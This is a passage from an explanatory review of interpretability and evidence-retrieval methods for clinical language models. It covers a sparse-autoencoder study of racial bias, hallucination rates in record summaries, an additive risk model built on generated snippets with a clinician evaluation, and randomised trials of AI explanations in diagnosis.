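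In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tried to find and remove such influences with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE translates a model's internal numbers into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. They searched two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for the features that best predicted a patient's race from a discharge summary. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The most predictive feature responded to "African American", conditions that are more common among Black patients, cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

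To see whether this feature affects the output, they strengthened it and asked whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. If $z_r$ is the feature's activation and $z_{\max}$ the largest activation of any feature, the new value is

$$z_r' = z_r + \alpha z_{\max}$$

where α sets the strength. The share of yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening the corresponding "white" features changed it by −1 and 9 points. None of the models' written explanations gave race as a reason, even though the prompt had made them state the patient's race first.

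These numbers don't measure bias in ordinary use, because Ahsan and Wallace chose α partly to produce many yes answers while keeping the text fluent. A feature that responds to gunshot wounds may also represent violence as well as race, so strengthening it probably changes more than the patient's race. Even so, the association between race and violence is troubling, and the explanations left out whatever the intervention had added.

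Switching off the feature worked best on an artificial task. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and switching off the feature lowered it to 46%. The team then returned to the evidence-finding question, using real hospital summaries in which they changed only the stated race. For uterine fibroids, calling the patient Black raised the log odds of a yes by 0.51, enough to raise a 50% probability to about 62%. The increases were 0.15 for cocaine abuse and 0.18 for gestational hypertension. Switching off every race-related feature they could find barely helped. A plain instruction to make no assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of five tasks, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected, making the model more likely to answer yes for white patients.

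In *What (if anything) can interpretability do for healthcare?*, a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wallace expects language models to reshape healthcare and possibly improve care at scale, but warns that careless deployment may worsen existing biases and exploit spurious correlations. In the abstract, he writes that it is unclear whether methods that examine a model's internals can offer "actionable insights" in realistic medical tasks. The SAE study's results support that doubt, because the method that worked best on realistic notes was adding one sentence to the prompt.

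### Searching records in 2026

Hospitals now use much stronger models than Flan-T5 on real records. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a system at Stanford that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's whole record from inside the hospital's software. It runs on Stanford's secure cloud, which hosts models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so privacy rules no longer have to limit teams to small models, as they did Ahsan's. In the three months after its general launch, 1,075 trained users held 23,000 sessions, and diagnostic radiology was one of the two busiest departments. About 28% of queries were requests to look something up, such as whether a patient had had recent chemotherapy.

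Language models still invent things when they summarise records. In 719 summaries, Shah and colleagues estimated an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradicted the record) per summary. Half of the summaries had at most one error of either kind. These rates aren't comparable with Mistral's 4.9%, because a summary contains many claims and a snippet contains one or two. In the pilot, most errors concerned the order of events, numbers such as lab values, who had done what, or the overall plan of care. A system that copies sentences word for word would avoid many of these errors.

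In the closest recent test to Ahsan's, twenty radiologists judged short patient histories for 241 imaging examinations. *Radiologically Relevant Clinical History Summarization with Large Language Models*, by Serapio, Chen and colleagues (*Radiology*, August 2026), compared histories that models wrote from past notes with the lines that referring doctors had put on the request. The radiologists rated the models' histories as more complete and more factual. They ranked those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, first overall in 44% of evaluations. They gave Claude's histories the top mark for factuality in only 68%. The study measured radiologists' preferences, and AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs fill the communication gap with referring clinicians?* notes that whether the histories improve diagnosis still needs investigation.

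Some ChatEHR users had expected citations, which would make errors easier to catch. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system that extracts a fixed list of facts from heart-failure patients' records, then writes a summary with links from key details to the source documents. In a pilot, physicians who relied on these summaries often reviewed charts faster without losing accuracy.

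## Risk prediction that shows how much each piece of evidence counts

Ahsan's system gives a clinician a list of snippets, but it doesn't estimate how likely the diagnosis is or how much each snippet matters. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023) had tried to provide both in *CHiLL*, using a simpler kind of evidence. A language model answers a clinician's yes-or-no questions about a patient's notes, such as whether the patient has an enlarged heart. A linear model then multiplies each answer by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights show which answers raise the predicted risk.

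The team asked Flan-T5 twelve questions about patients' intensive-care records in MIMIC-III: whether each of ten common ICD codes applied, whether the patient had a chronic illness, and whether the condition was life-threatening. The answers predicted readmission within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.626, close to the 0.645 of a linear model that used the real codes. They predicted death in hospital better than the real codes did (0.806 against 0.697). A linear model with 30,000 words as inputs was more accurate than either, scoring 0.694 for readmission and 0.872 for death, but it has too many weights for a person to interpret.

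Readable weights can reveal odd behaviour in a model. For a second task, sorting chest X-ray reports, a radiologist wrote 105 questions and checked the model's weights. One sign of a collapsed lung counted against atelectasis (loss of air from part of the lung), although a collapsed lung causes atelectasis. The team suspects that radiologists who find a collapsed lung often don't report the atelectasis, and that the model had learned this pattern.

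McInerney and colleagues warn that how the language model arrives at its answers "remains opaque". For instance, its answer to "Is the patient at risk of death?" predicts death well, but asking that question leaves the whole prediction to a step that nobody can inspect.

### How the scores combine

The 2024 system uses snippets from past notes, instead of yes-or-no answers, to estimate the risk of cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) in intensive-care patients. Flan-T5 searches the notes for the three conditions and for risk factors from a clinician's list, such as trouble swallowing for pneumonia and unexplained weight loss for cancer. It uses the same two-step prompts as Ahsan's system.

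ClinicalBERT then turns each snippet into a vector separately. The snippet's score for a condition is the dot product of this vector and a vector for that condition. A positive score raises the estimated risk and a negative score lowers it. Every snippet gets a score for all three conditions, so evidence that Flan-T5 found for pneumonia can lower the estimated risk of cancer. This design is a neural additive model, meaning that a neural network scores each input separately and the model then only adds or averages the scores.

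The scores are in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p) for a probability p. A probability of 50% is 0 on this scale and 10% is about −2.2. The model starts from the condition's prevalence in the training data, π, and adds the average score of the E snippets:

$$P(y=1)=\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\frac{1}{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E}s_j\Big)$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of snippet j and σ converts log odds back to a probability. Suppose 10% of patients have the condition and a record yields three snippets with scores of +3.0, +0.6 and −0.6.

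| Evidence | Average score | Log odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −2.20 | 10% |
| First snippet alone | +3.0 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Second snippet alone | +0.6 | −1.60 | 17% |
| Third snippet alone | −0.6 | −2.80 | 6% |
| All three | +1.0 | −1.20 | 23% |
| All three and 17 snippets that score zero | +0.15 | −2.05 | 11% |

Averaging the scores lets the 17 neutral snippets halve the predicted risk, even though they contain no evidence either way. Most neural additive models add the scores instead, which would give 69% with or without the neutral snippets. McInerney and colleagues found that averaging worked better because records yield very different numbers of snippets. Averaging also limits the effect of copied text, since a sum would count the same fact again in every note that repeats it.

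But averaging stops independent evidence from adding up. A patient with one snippet that scores +1.0 and a patient with five such snippets both get a predicted risk of 23%. The model also can't represent facts that matter mainly in combination, such as recent surgery and anticoagulants, unless one snippet mentions both.

The dilution may explain why the risks based on single snippets looked "somewhat artificially inflated" to the team. They suggest that strong snippets may be compensating for neutral ones, or that the ranking selects extreme scores. The first explanation is plausible. For the patient with 20 snippets to reach 23%, the first snippet would need a score of +20 if the others stayed the same, and that score alone would imply a risk of practically 100%. The team told the clinicians who tested the system to judge mainly whether a snippet moved the risk in the right direction.

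The team set the starting point from the prevalence instead of letting the model learn it, so another hospital could use its own prevalence. At a prevalence of 2%, the same three snippets give a risk of about 5%. This only works if the evidence means the same thing at both hospitals.

The system ranks the snippets by how far they move the predictions. It squares a snippet's score for each of the three conditions and takes the mean:

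$$\text{rank score}_j=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}s_{ij}^2$$

A snippet with scores of 3, 0 and 0 gets a rank score of 3, while one with scores of 1, 1 and 1 gets a rank score of 1. The team preferred strong evidence about one condition to weak evidence about several. Squaring the scores also removes their sign, so strong evidence against a condition ranks as high as equally strong evidence for it.

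### Labels from later notes

To train the model, the team needed to know which diagnosis each patient eventually received and roughly when. If the input includes a note in which a doctor has already made the diagnosis, the model can succeed just by finding that note. ICD codes don't date diagnoses precisely enough to prevent this, so the team used Flan-T5 to extract the labels from the notes. It first classified whether a note contained a confident diagnosis, then described the diagnosis, and finally turned the description into a list of terms. Software matched the terms to the three conditions.

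Small changes to the prompts affected the output here too. An early version of the third prompt asked for a list of diagnostic terms without allowing the answer "none", and the model sometimes answered "pneumonia" for a note in which pneumonia had been ruled out. The team fixed this and removed the diagnosis made on admission, which is often wrong.

When clinicians checked the final labels, about 80% or more were correct for each condition. They checked only the notes in which Flan-T5 had found a diagnosis, so the result doesn't show how many diagnoses it missed. The labels also reproduce doctors' errors. If nobody ever recognised a patient's cancer, the patient counts as a negative example, and the model is trained to treat the early signs as harmless. McInerney and colleagues accept this limitation and focus on delayed diagnoses, where the correct diagnosis eventually appears in the record.

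### Four clinicians and 24 patients

Four clinicians from the team tested the system by imagining that they were seeing an intensive-care patient's chart for the first time. They read the chart quickly, taking almost three minutes on average, and rated each condition as unlikely, somewhat likely or very likely. They then saw the predicted risks, followed by the snippets one at a time. They could stop after two snippets or ask for up to ten.

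The test covered 24 patients and three versions of the system. One version sorted the generated snippets by Flan-T5's confidence in them instead of by rank score, and another used raw sentences from the record in place of generated snippets. No clinician saw the same patient twice.

| Version | Snippets rated | Useful or very useful |
|---|---|---|
| Generated snippets, sorted by rank score (full system) | 53 | 37.8% |
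| Generated snippets, sorted by confidence | 55 | 24.2% |
| Raw sentences, sorted by rank score | 56 | 25.6% |

These percentages are averages over the four clinicians. In raw counts, the full system produced 20 useful snippets, compared with 10 for confidence sorting and 13 for raw sentences. The advantage over raw sentences is uncertain, because a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two versions were equally good. One clinician rated the full system lowest, but saw only five or six snippets from each of the other versions.

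The team left out the 2020 ranker and similarity search because each rating took so much clinician time. As a result, nobody has compared the group's three systems on the same patients.

### What interpretability costs in accuracy

McInerney and colleagues conclude that the additive model "does not sacrifice predictive quality". They compared it with ClinicalBERT and with Longformer, a language model for long texts, neither of which shows what each piece of evidence contributed.

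| Model | Input | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Full record | 0.796 | 0.555 | 0.288 | 0.379 |
| ClinicalBERT | Full record | 0.756 | 0.656 | 0.168 | 0.268 |
| Additive model | Full record, by sentence | 0.795 | 0.565 | 0.205 | 0.301 |
| ClinicalBERT | Generated snippets | 0.740 | 0.516 | 0.227 | 0.315 |
| Additive model (full system) | Generated snippets | 0.733 | 0.536 | 0.150 | 0.234 |

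The claim holds on AUROC, where the additive model matches Longformer on the full record and nearly matches ClinicalBERT on the snippets, but not on F1, because the additive model misses more diagnoses in both comparisons. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the cut-off above which a risk counts as a yes. Neutral evidence pulls the additive model's risks towards the prevalence, which may leave too few patients above the cut-off. If so, a lower cut-off would recover some of the missed diagnoses.

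The additive model that matched Longformer reads raw sentences and is not the one the clinicians preferred. Switching to generated snippets lowers its AUROC from 0.795 to 0.733. The team acknowledges this loss and accepts it in exchange for more useful evidence. At the cut-off in the table, the full system identifies only 15% of the diagnoses.

### Seven changes of mind

After seeing the evidence, the clinicians changed their estimates in 7 of 58 sessions.

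| Version | Evidence | Change in the clinician's estimate | Diagnosis in later notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by confidence | Dense areas in the right lung | Pneumonia: unlikely to somewhat likely | Pneumonia |
| Sorted by confidence | Rapid atrial fibrillation | Pulmonary oedema: unlikely to somewhat likely | Pulmonary oedema |
| Raw sentences | Basal cell skin cancer | Cancer: unlikely to very likely | Pulmonary oedema |
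| Raw sentences | Patient waiting for a "biopsy" | Cancer: unlikely to somewhat likely | Pulmonary oedema |
| Raw sentences | Shadows low in both lungs, possibly pneumonia | Pneumonia: somewhat to very likely; pulmonary oedema: somewhat likely to unlikely | None of the three |
| Full system | X-ray showed pneumonia | Pneumonia: somewhat to very likely | None of the three |
| Full system | History of chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | Cancer: unlikely to very likely | None of the three |

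Only two estimates moved towards the diagnosis in the later notes, both with the version sorted by confidence. The full system changed two estimates, neither of which matched a later label. The team suggests that the evidence may help clinicians catch more diagnoses, with some additional false alarms, but seven cases are too few to establish that.

The labels may also understate how well the full system performs. Leukaemia is a cancer, so the clinician who saw that snippet was right to raise the estimate. The label could be missing because no later note stated the diagnosis confidently, or because the software didn't match "leukaemia" to "cancer". Both of the full system's snippets name the disease outright, so they were easy to find, but the clinicians had apparently missed this evidence when they skimmed the chart.

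### Invented evidence near the top

A clinician later compared 42 of the generated snippets with their source notes and found that five were wholly or partly hallucinated. Four of the five came from the full system, and clinicians had rated three of those four as useful. So about 3 of the full system's 20 snippets rated useful were at least partly false.

One snippet listed a bleeding colon lesion that, according to the note, the patient no longer had. Another listed a history of heart failure when the note mentioned only bypass surgery. In the third, Flan-T5 labelled a pituitary adenoma a brain tumour, a term clinicians don't usually use for that growth. The clinicians thought they had already seen all three details when they read the chart. McInerney and colleagues suspect that some hallucinated evidence was true of the patient at another time, even though the note in question didn't support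 it.

Four against one is a small difference, but there is a reason to expect it. The rank score puts the evidence that moves the prediction most at the top, and a false report of serious disease moves it a lot. Sorting by confidence tends to put invented evidence lower, since Ahsan and colleagues had found that Flan-T5 was usually less confident in it. Combining the two rankings might keep some of the benefits of each.

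### Which steps a clinician can inspect

The averaging is faithful because, once the snippets have their scores, the final log odds are exactly the starting value plus each snippet's score divided by the number of snippets. Readers can't calculate each sentence's contribution this way from the attention weights in the 2020 ranker, because that model blends the sentences and then passes the result through further layers.

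The display can still mislead clinicians because it shows, next to each snippet, the risk that the model would predict if the record contained nothing else. In the example with 20 snippets, the first would appear with a risk of 69%, although it adds only 0.15 to the log odds of the actual prediction. The clinicians also looked at an average of 3.2 snippets per patient, while the model's accuracy began to fall when the team limited it to fewer than 20. Clinicians therefore don't see most of the evidence behind a prediction unless they keep asking for more.

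A clinician can't inspect the earlier steps to find out why Flan-T5 answered yes or why ClinicalBERT gave a snippet +3.0 rather than +0.3. ClinicalBERT receives the query and the age of the note along with the snippet, so a high score might come from the word "pneumonia" in the query rather than from the cough in the evidence. Rescoring the same snippets under different queries would show how often this happens.

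Sometimes Flan-T5 includes its own conclusion in the evidence. The snippet about atrial fibrillation, which changed a clinician's mind, ended with the sentence "The patient is at risk of pulmonary edema." When ClinicalBERT scores such a snippet, the score may only reflect Flan-T5's prediction. The team had identified the same problem in *CHiLL* with questions about the risk of death.

### Whether explanations improve diagnoses

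The simulation couldn't show whether evidence makes doctors more accurate than the prediction alone, because no group of clinicians saw only the prediction. Xu, Hu and colleagues included such a group in the randomised experiment they report in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026). They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from 12 images each. Every physician received an AI model's predictions, with either no explanation, a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V.

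Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by about 26 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by about 18. The difference between the two could easily be chance (p = 0.268), since the 95% confidence interval for adding the explanation runs from 21 points worse to 4 points better. Zewe reports for MIT, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, which is true of the averages but leaves out this uncertainty. With written explanations, the physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy (0.494, compared with 0.084 without AI).

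Xu and colleagues also found that wrong predictions barely reduced the physicians' accuracy, which they attribute to the physicians' expertise. But the physicians were right 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

A second randomised experiment suggests the opposite. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. However, GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%). When the team analysed only the cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every group, the reasoning had no significant effect, although a separate analysis that adjusted for correctness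 still favoured it.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their view that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it about as often with a flawed chain of reasoning (94.0%) as with a sound one (90.8%).

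Other recent experiments found that explanations had little effect on accuracy. In one of the better-designed studies in the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRIs with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with added heatmaps, but the gain from heatmaps was not significant. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, showed 22 general practitioners four explanation formats. The format affected their speed and trust but not their accuracy, which had little room to improve because it was above 95% with both the more and the less reliable AI.

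These results don't transfer directly to evidence from patient records. A heatmap or a paragraph about a skin lesion mostly describes an image the doctor can already see, while a snippet from a patient's record can contain something she hasn't read. The explanations in the skin experiment also weren't faithful, since GPT-4V generated justifications for a diagnosis that a different model had made.

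It may also matter whether doctors see the AI's output before or after making their own diagnosis. When Xu and colleagues showed physicians the output first, written explanations increased by 19 percentage points the share who were right only when the AI was right. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, as the clinicians in the 2024 simulation did. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped physicians most before they had formed a hypothesis and did little afterwards.
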